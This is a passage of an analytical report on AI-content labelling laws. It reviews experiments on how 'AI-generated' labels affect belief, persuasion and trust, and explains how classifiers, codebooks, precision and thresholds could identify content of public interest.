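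Rules based on medium have the same weakness. A duty limited to video would miss the Slovak recording and the Biden robocall, and a duty limited to video, images and sound would miss the Iranian news stories. A duty that covers AI content in every medium would still miss deceptive content made for a few hundred dollars with a hired actor or misleading editing.

Displacement should be a bigger problem for rules on consumer fraud than for rules on campaigns, because a fraudster's goal is less tied to the subject. Someone who sells fake pills can sell fake face cream with the same synthetic doctor, so a rule limited to pills invites the switch. Someone who wants to damage a candidate has to mention the candidate, or at least the election, and can't switch to an unrelated subject. But campaigns can get around a rule that covers only candidates by faking content about an issue instead, as Jonathan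 Lockwood did with his Portland riot scene.

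## Do AI labels change what people believe, and does the subject matter?

A disclosure duty can cover the right content and still do little good if people miss the label, ignore it or draw the wrong conclusion from it. In most experiments, labels make people believe misleading AI images slightly less. Labels can also make people doubt accurate content, and they do little to make written arguments less persuasive. Hardly any experiments compare topics directly, so there is little evidence on whether a label works better on an election video than on a travel video.

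### Labels on misleading images

Process-based labels such as "AI-generated" describe how content was made, while harm-based labels such as "Misleading" warn viewers that it may deceive them. A platform can attach "AI-generated" as soon as it knows which tool made an image, but somebody has to judge the content before attaching "Misleading".

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested both kinds in two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans (*Labeling AI-generated media online*, 2025). Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-generated and misleading. Some saw the post alone, and the rest saw it with one of several labels in a small banner below the image. Participants said how likely they were to share or like the post. After an unrelated task meant to distract them, they rated how much they believed the post's main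 claim.

Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.25 means about 60% of the people who saw no label believed the claim more strongly than the average person who saw one. The effect is modest, and most people who would have believed the claim without a label probably still did.

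The drop in belief depended on the label's wording. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label that disclosed the use of AI and warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34, more than either message alone.

The "AI-generated" label lowered people's stated likelihood of sharing the post by only 0.04 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.07 in the other, and both differences could be due to chance. In the first experiment, the three labels that did not mention AI all made people less willing to share. A process-based label may be enough if a legislature only wants viewers to know where an image came from, but it probably needs to require a warning as well if it wants fewer people to share a fabricated confession.

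Every post in these experiments was misleading, so they can't show how a label affects beliefs about accurate posts. Each participant also saw only one post and answered questions about it, whereas someone scrolling through hundreds of posts pays less attention. Even in the experiments, some participants said they had not noticed the label at first.

### Labels on written arguments

Labels seem to have less effect on whether an argument persuades people. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for one of four policies from 0 to 100, before and after reading a message in favour of it written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The policies concerned geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. The researchers told some participants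 that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author.

Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and by about as much with an AI label as without one. The estimated difference was 0.11 points, plus or minus just under two points, so a label might have removed up to about a fifth of the persuasive effect without the experiment detecting it. More than nine in ten people who saw a label believed it, so inattention doesn't explain the result. The AI label also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

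The experiment may understate the effect of an ordinary label. Its label described the AI model as an expert, which a legal notice would not do. The researchers also corrected factual errors in the messages and asked the model for arguments based on evidence and expert endorsement, a style that may persuade readers whoever the author is. Gallegos and colleagues expect that an AI label would weaken a more personal, human-sounding appeal more. They chose policies on which few Americans have firm opinions, because a message that persuades nobody can't show whether a label weakens persuasion.

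*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a larger test, run in Britain in mid-2024 with 3,861 participants. They came from a random sample of addresses, which represents the public better than the volunteer panels that most label studies use. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, in the style of a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated it.

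The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also made people slightly less interested in learning about the policy, but it had no detectable effect on whether they supported it. In both experiments, an AI label made little difference to people's opinions about a policy. The results on accuracy differ, perhaps because the British sample was large enough to show a small effect or because people trust "ChatGPT" less than "an expert AI model".

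In the British study, half the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI, which mentioned that news media had begun to use it. The label reduced the article's perceived accuracy less for them than for the other participants. The estimates imply a penalty of about 0.08 points with the explanation and 0.24 without it. In 2024, more than half of the people who read the explanation had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The same label might therefore have a smaller effect on readers now, as people get used to AI.

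One plausible explanation for why labels affect images and arguments differently is that a label's effect depends on whether people treat the content as a record of something. A photograph of an explosion is evidence because a camera was there, so learning that AI made the picture removes most of the reason to believe it, but an argument for importing cheaper drugs is as good or bad whoever wrote it. A realism test is based on the same distinction. Nobody has established this explanation, though, because the image and text experiments differ in other ways too.

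### Labels on accurate content

AI-generated pictures often accompany true stories, and AI-written text can be correct. An AI label doesn't show whether a claim is true, but many people seem to take it as a warning. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint, reports two survey experiments on political news posts with 11,044 participants. Labels made people less likely to think that the AI-generated images were authentic, as intended, but also less willing to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true.

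Wrongly believing that an image is AI-generated can do similar damage. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little on average. But people who thought the picture was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even if the photograph was real, and they rated the outlet's quality lower by a similar amount. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated. Labels reduced these penalties modestly but did little to correct mistakes about the picture's origin.

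The most worrying result concerns health and science. In the *Journal of Science Communication*, Lin and Zhang report an experiment in which 433 people in China each read eight posts written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Four posts were about food safety and four about preventing disease. Half were true, and half repeated rumours that a Chinese fact-checking site had debunked. The researchers randomly chose some posts to carry a red notice saying that the content had been detected as AI-generated. Participants rated each post's credibility from one to five.

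In Lin and Zhang's study, an AI label lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points and raised that of false posts somewhat. Honest labelling would therefore reduce trust in a health agency's AI-written advice and increase trust in a seller of quack remedies. Lin and Zhang suggest that people associate machines with objectivity, which helps false claims that sound factual, but also see AI as cold, which counts against a careful explanation. They also say that favourable attitudes to AI in China may explain why their results differ from those of Western studies.

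A simpler possible explanation is that the label just made people less sure of their own judgement, which would pull high ratings down and low ratings up. This would produce the same pattern because the researchers used a pretest to keep only true posts that scored above 3.5 for credibility and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. The study also used only eight posts, measured credibility with a single question, and removed the usernames and like counts that people normally rely on. Its results are a reason to test health labels before requiring them widely, but not enough to conclude that the labels make false health claims more believable.

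Falling trust in accurate content matters most in the subjects that legislators tend to pick for disclosure duties, because a patient who distrusts sound medical advice may come to harm. The exemptions for reviewed messages in California and reviewed text in the EU reduce this risk.

### Political ads and the candidate who discloses

Researchers at New York University tested two of the notices that American states require. Marketplace interviewed Scott Brennen, who led the study, for *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). About a thousand participants watched ads for invented candidates in county elections. Some ads had Michigan's notice, which states that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows something that did not occur. Others had Florida's, which states that the video was made wholly or partly with generative AI,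 and the rest had no notice.

Labels lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate who had used AI. The effects were small, partly because many viewers did not notice the label, and appeared only when the candidate belonged to the viewer's own party or to no party, probably because viewers already had a low opinion of the other party's candidates. Brennen points out that the effects could still matter, since campaign ads rarely change votes but can affect turnout and donations among a candidate's own supporters.

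The researchers did not expect the result for attack ads. Without a notice, viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally. A notice lowered the attacker's rating but did not improve the target's. A candidate smeared by a fake would therefore benefit from a notice only through the opponent's lower rating. Other experiments also suggest that disclosure does not undo a smear. In *Seeing is Believing*, Clark and Lewandowsky showed people deepfake videos explicitly flagged as fake, including one of a fictional local politician talking in a bar. According to a software vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, the videos showed people confessing to crimes or moral failings, and many participants still relied on them when judging guilt. The three experiments were small, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Petrova's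 *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026) describes a separate study in which fact-checks did not repair all the damage.

The wording mattered here too, since viewers thought of AI only when the label mentioned it. Those who saw ads with Michigan's notice mostly guessed that someone had used video editing, the same guess viewers made about ads with no notice. Brennen thinks they still took a good deal from the word "manipulated", so a legislature may have to choose between telling voters that AI was involved and telling them that something is wrong.

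According to a digest on Slashdot, a technology news site, the New York researchers found the penalty for both deceptive and more harmless uses of AI. A penalty is appropriate for a candidate who fakes an opponent's speech, but it makes less sense for one who used AI to generate a sunset. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants tested two versions of an ad for an invented mayoral candidate, one of which had an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that approval of the message fell sharply when an AI disclaimer appeared, even in the version made without AI. Disclaimers in large type reduced trust, and many viewers overlooked those in small type. This test supports the same conclusion as the university study, but it is weaker evidence because the association's members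 make political ads and would prefer fewer disclaimers, and the report gives no sample size.

Outside politics, *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. An advertiser or candidate who expects this reaction has a reason not to disclose. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect some candidates to disclose more often, to avoid enforcement or a public backlash. Which incentive is stronger will depend on how likely an undisclosed fake is to be caught. If detection is rare, the loss of trust will fall mostly on campaigns that obey the law.

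A law requiring labels only on deceptive uses of AI would spare political ads with harmless AI images, such as a generated sunset, from the penalty. But participants in the New York study supported this option less than labeling every use of AI in political ads or banning deceptive uses.

### Does a label work differently on different subjects?

Most of these experiments cover a single subject or average over several. The table shows how much they differ in other ways.

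| Experiment | Subject | Medium | Participants | What the label stated | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | mixed, all misleading | images | 7,579 Americans | AI-generated, manipulated and others | belief falls |
| Gallegos and colleagues | four policies | text | 1,601 Americans | written by an expert AI model | persuasion unchanged |
| Wang and colleagues | basic income | news article | 3,861 Britons | generated by ChatGPT | perceived accuracy falls, support unchanged |
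| Lin and Zhang | food and disease | text | 433 people in China | detected as AI-generated | true posts lose credibility, false posts gain |
| Marketplace (New York University) | local elections | video ads | about 1,000 | wording of two state laws | candidate who used AI loses trust |

In the table, labels worked on misleading images, backfired on health posts and had no effect on policy arguments, but the studies differed in more than subject. The health study was the only one in China, and the policy study was the only one that described the AI as an expert. These differences could explain the results just as well as the subject does.

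Testing whether subject matters requires varying it within one experiment, so that similar people see the same label on posts about different things. Li, Yang and Yu came close in *Nudging Perceived Credibility*, an online experiment that varied both the label and the category of content. Their 236 participants rated some categories as more credible than others, but the label had no significant overall effect on credibility. They report that the label's effect varied with participants' prior experience, but report no such variation between categories.

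The sample of 236 people was too small to settle the matter. If each person had judged one post, with the posts divided evenly between two categories and between labelled and unlabelled, each group would have had 59 people. The margin of error on the difference between the two label effects would then have been about half a standard deviation, twice the effect that Wittenberg and colleagues found for images. The same design would need about 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two label effects. Fewer would be enough if each person judged several posts.

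Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied the type of health information instead, comparing general questions with questions about symptoms and treatments. Their 142 online participants trusted information less when the label credited AI than when it credited a human professional, even when the label was false. The type of question made no difference to trust or to the label's effect, and a laboratory study with 40 people produced similar results. All three types concerned health, so the results don't show whether a label works differently on medical advice than on a campaign ad or a recipe.

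Lin and Zhang's two topics differed in one respect. The label boosted false posts about food less among people with negative attitudes to AI, but there was no such pattern for false posts about disease. The study used two false posts on each topic, so the difference could easily come from the particular posts.

Advertising is a looser comparison. Screenvoice describes a test of four kinds of AI label on commercial ads with 900 American respondents, in which no label reduced any measure of the ads' performance. In the New York study, by contrast, trust in candidates fell. People may expect artifice in a commercial but expect a politician to show them something real. Or the tests may have measured different things, since a viewer can distrust an advertiser and still remember the brand.

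There is no good evidence that labels work better on elections or health than on other subjects, but the studies are too small to rule it out. For now, the case for topic-based rules has to rest on differences in harm between subjects.

### The implied authenticity effect

People who have seen labels on some posts may assume that unlabelled posts are real, which is called the implied authenticity effect. It is a version of the implied truth effect, an older finding from fact-checking research that warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the older effect persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. Telling the public which subjects a law covers might therefore not prevent the mistake.

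In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested the effect of labels on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Participants each saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six with real photographs from news outlets and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images that had circulated online. For each post, they said whether the event shown had really happened. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images had a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

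Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the images that carried them by similar amounts, 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. Wittenberg and colleagues earlier found that stronger warnings had larger effects. The German result may differ because participants who saw "Misleading" could also read, in smaller text below it, that the post contained AI-generated media, so both groups received the same disclosure.

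People who had seen labels elsewhere found unlabelled images more authentic by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the direct effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found the same kind of spillover in two much larger experiments with 11,044 participants. LeeYouk also summarises a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels on AI images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made pictures.

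The spillover does harm if it makes people trust unlabelled fakes more. If it makes them more confident in real photographs, it helps them, and it may also make it harder for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. In the German study, trust in real photographs clearly rose, by 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust in unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which could be chance. The sample was too small to show that the two increases differ.

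The spillover counts against narrow rules because they leave more fakes unlabelled. On the same scale, a label lowered belief in an AI image by 0.091, and exposure to labels raised belief in the average unlabelled image by 0.019. If a rule labels one fake and misses five, the drop in belief in the labelled fake roughly equals the total rise in belief in the other five, so a rule that labels fewer than about one in six misleading images could do more harm than good. If the increase for unlabelled fakes is 0.011, the threshold is about one in nine.

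A law limited to elections could fall below that threshold even if every campaign obeyed it, because it would leave fake doctors and fake bank executives unlabelled. Broader rules also leave fakes unlabelled when platforms fail to apply them. LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, which found platform labels on only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified. That share is still above both thresholds, so on these estimates the labels did more good than harm.

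The argument against narrow rules is incomplete, however, because the posts in the German study and the preprint were mostly political. Neither study shows whether a label on a campaign video makes people trust an unlabelled video about vitamins. If the effect stays within a subject, a narrow rule that catches nearly every fake in its own area would cause little misplaced trust. Trust in unlabelled content can also be justified. If clinics follow the law, a Californian patient who assumes that a person has checked an unlabelled clinical message will usually be right.

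Labelling genuine content could reduce the problem. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that in the earlier research on fact-checks, a "Verified" mark on true headlines removed the implied truth effect, and they suggest testing a "Human-made" label. Posts with neither label would then look unchecked instead of authentic.

### Do people stop noticing labels?

Broad rules have the opposite risk. If most of the labels people see are on harmless content, people may start ignoring all labels. This effect, called label fatigue, is the main psychological argument for limiting disclosure duties to a few subjects.

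None of the experiments above tests for label fatigue. Most gave each person one labelled item or a handful, and fatigue would take weeks or months to develop. Wittenberg and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that labels have diminishing returns with repeated exposure, but note that their own design could not detect this. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), a researcher named Kreps calls constant vigilance "tiring" and thinks it may lead people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise. That is an expert's opinion about scepticism in general, not a measurement of how people respond to labels.

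Some findings are consistent with fatigue, since familiarity with AI or technology seems to weaken people's reactions to labels. In the British study, people who had just read about AI reacted less to the label, and in the political consultants' test, viewers who knew more about technology were less likely to lose trust. But a weaker reaction to a label on an accurate article is an improvement, so these results don't show that people would also ignore a label on a fake. The viewers who missed small labels don't prove fatigue either, because those labels were hard to notice.

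Users do not seem to worry about seeing too many labels. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an analysis of how platforms label AI content under EU law, reports that people generally value AI labels and would prefer them on all AI-generated content on social media. Opinions were more mixed in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of labels on images. Some participants wanted labels on every AI image, while others would limit them to contentious images or images of people. Preferences stated in a survey are a poor guide to what people will notice after a year of seeing labels.

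Suppose that a person sees ten misleading AI images in a month. A narrow rule labels four of them, and a broad rule labels all ten, along with hundreds of harmless pictures. If the labels were equally effective under both rules, the broad rule would prevent two and a half times as much false belief. By this rough calculation, fatigue would have to remove more than 60% of each label's effect before the narrow rule prevented more. If the narrow rule also raised belief in the six unlabelled images by the German estimate, fatigue would have to remove nearly three-quarters.

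The calculation leaves out the harm to accurate content, which is probably a bigger problem for broad rules than fatigue. A broad rule labels true stories with AI illustrations and sound advice that AI helped to write, and several experiments have found that people believe such content less when it is labelled. A narrow rule has the same effect, but only within its subject. A researcher could measure both effects by giving some people a feed that labels all AI content and others a feed that labels only political AI content, then testing after several months which fakes and which true posts each group believed.

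## How could a model recognise content of public interest?

A platform that labels AI content only when it concerns matters of public interest first has to find that content, and no staff could read every post. The obvious tool is a classifier, software that sorts items into categories. Researchers have built classifiers for political posts, advertisements, health messages and claims that deserve a fact-check. These categories only partly overlap with the EU's "matters of public interest", but building a classifier for the EU category would take much the same steps.

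### Why the text is not enough

If a chatbot summarises a town council's decision to close a swimming pool and a news site publishes the summary unchecked, the EU's labelling duty for text applies. The duty does not cover the same text if an editor has reviewed it and the publisher takes responsibility for it, or if only the person who asked for it can read it. It probably does not cover the text if a novelist uses it as a fictional newspaper cutting.

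Publication, purpose and review depend on what people do with a text, and the words are identical in all four cases. A classifier that receives only those words therefore has to give the same answer every time, and will be wrong in at least one case.

A model can estimate the subject of a text, and perhaps whether the text conveys any information. The other facts needed have to come from records, account data or people, and how much of that information the software can use depends on where it runs.

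### Three places to run the classifier

| Place | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI system, at generation | prompt, conversation, uploaded files, certainty that AI made the output | audience, publication, later edits and review |
| Platform, at upload | account, caption, media file, and for ads the sponsor and targeting | editorial review, purpose of unpaid posts, often whether AI was involved |
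| Publisher, before publication | purpose, audience, use of AI, editor's approval | little, but outsiders cannot check it |

The company that runs an AI system can learn a lot from prompts. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, had two language models apply the same written instructions to users' messages in 4.3 million public chatbot conversations. A message counted as political if it concerned real public power or government, so a question about how a benefit works qualified, but office politics did not. Political conversations made up 3.3% and 3.9% of two of the collections, and 18.7% of a third, which contained only conversations that users chose to share.

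About 65% of the political messages asked for information or an explanation, and only 13% asked for help with writing or editing. A chatbot that put a visible label on every political answer would therefore mostly label text that nobody publishes. Even when users asked for writing help, many of the drafts would go to a single reader, such as the official who receives a complaint.

A platform knows that a post is public and who posted it, and it knows much more about advertisements. *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025) uses 8,047 American election ads collected from Meta's public archive, which lists each ad's text, the page that ran it, who paid, the approximate spending, and the audience by age, gender and state. Audience figures exist only after an ad has run, so a platform can use them to review an ad later but not to assess it at upload.

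Platforms also rely on advertisers to declare that an ad is political, but some don't. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025) cites an estimate that Meta's systems missed 92.3% of undeclared political ads in the EU. Paid posts by influencers are even harder to identify. *Computational Studies in Influencer Marketing* (2025), a literature review, notes that a post may not show whether an influencer was paid or simply holds the opinion.

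Recognition also depends on which parts of a post the software analyses. The classifier in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) used only the text that accompanied each post, even when the post was mainly a picture or video. This takes little computation and is often sufficient, but it would probably miss a video about a hospital closure with the caption "Unbelievable!"

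A publisher may have little need for a classifier. Its publishing software can record whether AI wrote or changed an article and whether an editor approved it afterwards, and the site can treat its whole news section as being of public interest. A model would help mainly with exceptions, such as an AI-written product description that makes a health claim. But this approach relies on publishers to judge their own content, and a site that ignores the rule will not run the software.

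### Writing the codebook and testing it on people

Wherever the classifier runs, someone has to turn the legal definition into a codebook, a set of written instructions for sorting items into categories. A phrase such as "relevant to society at large" has to become rules that different people would apply in the same way. For example, a rule about a football club's ticket prices might include an article about a disputed price rise but exclude a price list.

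*MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for identifying claims worth fact-checking. A claim qualifies if it has implications for matters such as policy, health or safety, if it is controversial, if it could change opinions or behaviour, or if it comes from an influential source. Opinions, matters of taste, trivia and common knowledge don't qualify, so a shop's closing time is excluded. Much of this would suit the EU definition, but the rules would have to include opinions, because the European Commission counts them as information for the public.

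Models classify content more accurately when they are given rules for borderline cases. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four language models could classify what one political actor had done to another in news reports, using 15 categories. With category names alone, the average score was 0.457 on a scale from 0 to 1. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and examples with rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models using the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged, which brought them closer to human judgements.

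Next, at least two people label the same examples independently, and the researchers measure how often they agree. Raw percentage agreement is misleading when a category is rare. Two people who each flagged a random 2% of posts, without reading any, would agree on about 96% of all posts. Researchers therefore use measures that correct for chance. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is a similar measure for two people.

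Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled 100 texts for each of 14 political science studies, using codebooks based on the published articles. Their agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to about zero for emotive rhetoric. In four studies with few positive cases, they agreed on more than 85% of the texts but had an alpha below 0.45. When they rewrote one unclear codebook, their alpha for that task rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Low agreement can thus result from an unclear rule, and nobody can test a model properly against labels that people can't reproduce.

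Some subjects will be harder to classify than others. In *Beyond the Link*, Martinez-Serra, De La Fuente and colleagues (2025) had two people sort 1,140 visits to news pages in five countries into political and non-political, and a third person settle their disagreements. The two disagreed most about the economy, health and education. The EU's list would settle some of these disputes because it includes public health and economic developments, but people would still have to decide which health stories merit public debate.

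The examples should come from the place where the classifier will run. If 2% of posts are in scope, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 of them, so developers usually add posts that are likely to be in scope to the training data. They need a separate random sample for the final test, because a test set full of likely candidates would not represent ordinary traffic.

### Training a model or giving it instructions

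A developer with a codebook and labelled examples can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on the examples. The developer can also prompt a general-purpose language model with the codebook. Prompting makes the rule easy to change, since the developer only has to edit the instructions. Fine-tuning needs more labelled data, which may have to be relabelled if the rule changes.

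Fine-tuned models have usually been better than prompted ones at identifying claims worth checking. In the test by Hyben and colleagues, the best fine-tuned model classified 92% of claims correctly, compared with 79% for the best prompted model. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) reports that fine-tuned systems also consistently beat prompted ones in CheckThat!, a series of research competitions.

The gap between fine-tuned and prompted models in Hyben and colleagues' test may be partly an artefact. They took their formal examples of claims not worth checking from Wikipedia and many of the formal check-worthy claims from fact-checking articles, so a fine-tuned model could score well by recognising the style of each source. Newer models have also overtaken the prompted models they tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

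A third method leaves the model unchanged and corrects its scores. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Amatya, V and Setty, 2026) describes a system in which a model scores each claim from 0 to 1, and the score is then corrected using the most similar claims that people have already labelled. Suppose a new claim scores 0.8, and the three most similar claims scored 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. People judged only the last of these worth checking, so the correct scores were 0, 0 and 1. The model scored the three about 0.47 too high on average, so the new claim's score drops to 0.33, below the cut-off of 0.5.

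The correction helped small models most. One had flagged 66% of statements from American presidential debates when it should have flagged only 26.5%, and the correction raised its overall score from 0.57 to 0.76. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 gained little on the debates, where they already scored above 0.83.

### What happens when the category is rare

Three measures describe a classifier's errors. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of in-scope posts that it flags. Specificity is the share of out-of-scope posts that it leaves alone. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are in scope. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all posts that are in scope.

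Suppose a platform carries 1,000,000 posts, of which 20,000 (2%) are in scope. The table compares two settings of a classifier used to find them among the other 980,000.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99.5% |
| In-scope posts caught | 18,000 | 14,000 |
| In-scope posts missed | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Posts wrongly flagged | 49,000 | 4,900 |
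| Precision | 27% | 74% |

A specificity of 95% sounds good, but 5% of 980,000 is a large number, so almost three in four flags under the loose setting are wrong. The general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

On a platform where 2% of posts are in scope, a classifier with 90% sensitivity needs a specificity above 98.2% before most of its flags are right. On a news site where 60% of texts are in scope, a classifier with the same sensitivity and only 95% specificity would be right in 96% of its flags. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is misleading on the platform because software that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

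The test by Majumdar and colleagues shows the effect in practice, although it concerned harmful posts rather than posts of public interest. People judged that 2.7% of 1,000 random Bluesky posts broke the policy. The best model, Gemini 3.5, caught 67% of these with a precision of 55%, and GPT-5.6 caught 58% with a precision of 31%. Of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already flagged, 84% broke the policy, and both models had a precision of nearly 90% on this set. The random sample contained only 27 harmful posts, so a few different decisions would change its percentages noticeably.

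Specificity can also change with the mix of posts. The published figures imply that Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the acceptable posts in the random sample but about two-thirds of the acceptable posts that Bluesky had flagged, which were presumably much more borderline. Zu's classifier had a specificity of 79% on 3,000 hand-labelled messages, 43% of which were political. Its specificity must have been higher on ordinary conversations, because the system labelled fewer than 4% of them political in the two larger collections. Zu also used a preliminary screen to remove messages that were clearly not political.

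Cost also limits the choice of model. In Majumdar and colleagues' test, the open model Gemma 4 handled about 49 posts a minute with the full policy in its instructions. At that speed, a million posts would take about two weeks, so a platform would need 15 such set-ups to finish within a day.

### Choosing a threshold for labels

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the software acts. In the example, moving from the strict to the loose setting catches 4,000 more in-scope posts and adds 44,100 needless labels. The loose setting is therefore better only if missing one in-scope post does more harm than about 11 needless labels.

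If a model's score is a reliable probability, the software should flag a post when the score exceeds the harm of a wrong flag divided by the combined harm of a wrong flag and a miss. If a miss is four times as harmful as a needless label, the software should label any post that is more than 20% likely to be in scope. If wrongly removing a lawful post is nine times as harmful as leaving a bad one up, it should remove only posts that are more than 90% likely to break the rules.

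Wrong flags matter more when a system removes posts than when it labels them, because removal takes down a lawful post. A needlessly labelled post stays up, and the label is still true if AI made the post. Misses deserve more weight in labelling, since readers may mistake an unlabelled fake for something real. A labelling system can therefore use a lower threshold for flagging posts than a removal system.

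This argument assumes that the software correctly detects AI use. An "AI-generated" label on a photographer's real picture is a false statement about that person's work, which is much more serious than a needless label on an AI-made holiday scene. Needless labels also do harm, since several experiments found that they made people trust accurate content less. Few platforms would probably accept 11 needless labels for each extra post caught.

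### Human review, appeals and re-testing

People can review the posts that fall between the two thresholds. The software would automatically label the 18,900 posts that the strict setting flags and send reviewers the 48,100 that only the loose setting flags, of which about one in 12 is in scope. At 30 seconds per post, the review would take about 400 hours, or six minutes for each additional in-scope post.

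A cheaper way to choose cases for human review is to run several models and send people the texts on which the models disagree. Nakamura and colleagues found that 13 models disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided human coders as they did when the coders were unanimous. They also recommend using such texts to improve the codebook. But if every model makes the same mistake, the text never reaches a person, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases on which the models agree.

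Appeals bring in information the software lacked. A local paper might show that an editor had checked an article, or a photographer might supply the original file. A person who can change the decision should hear the appeal, and if the same dispute keeps recurring, the operator should use the results to make the rule clearer. But appeals mostly reveal wrong flags. An advertiser whose synthetic doctor escaped a label has no reason to complain, so the operator has to check random unlabelled posts to find misses.

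The operator also has to repeat the tests, because new subjects enter public debate, codebooks change and suppliers replace their models. Amatya and colleagues note that fact-checking organisations frequently update their guidelines on which claims deserve attention.

Overall scores can stay steady while many individual decisions change. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the codebook entries without changing their wording, 21.2% of the models' answers changed. In *Right Domain, Wrong Code* (Li and Fang, 2026), a setting that makes a model's output more random changed between 24% and 36% of answers, while accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. Such changes could add or remove labels on people's posts, so a new test should compare decisions on the same posts before and after a change, as well as the total score.

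### Results on related tasks

Language models do well when they only have to separate political content from everything else. In the Facebook study, Llama 3.3 classified 97% of 500 posts correctly, and the researchers then used it on about 187 million. But they had picked the 500 posts themselves, half political and half not, which probably left out many borderline cases. Martinez-Serra and colleagues found that most models agreed well with human coders on full news articles, though some tended to label non-political articles as political.

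Finer categories are much harder to assign. Li and Fang used 150,000 sentences from election manifestos in 32 languages, which trained coders had sorted into 56 categories within seven broad policy areas. On a subset of 30,000, the best prompted model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose the right category for 48% and the right area for 65%. A model fine-tuned on earlier manifestos chose the right category for 52% of a different subset. People find this scheme hard too, and in an older exercise coders matched the reference answer for 47% of a set of British sentences and 60% of a New Zealand set.

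The EU definition covers broad subjects and requires only a yes-or-no answer, so a model that confused two of those subjects would still answer correctly. Such mistakes would matter more under a law limited to one subject. For example, the models that Li and Fang tested often classified sentences against economic growth as environmental protection, which would lead to errors under a rule for environmental claims alone.

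*Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) compared GPT-4.1-mini with human coders at labelling the topics of politicians' tweets in several language families. Agreement (kappa) was 0.80 between the model and the coders, and 0.85 among the coders. The model's figure excludes tweets on which the coders disagreed, so it makes the model look better than it would on all the tweets.

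Evidence on advertising is thinner. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, used a small model that identified the type of advertising in about 90% of 113 videos. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 94.7%. These were commercial videos, and the task was partly to find undisclosed ads. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025) used six small and medium-sized models to look for political greenwashing in climate ads. The models often flagged it where research assistants did not.

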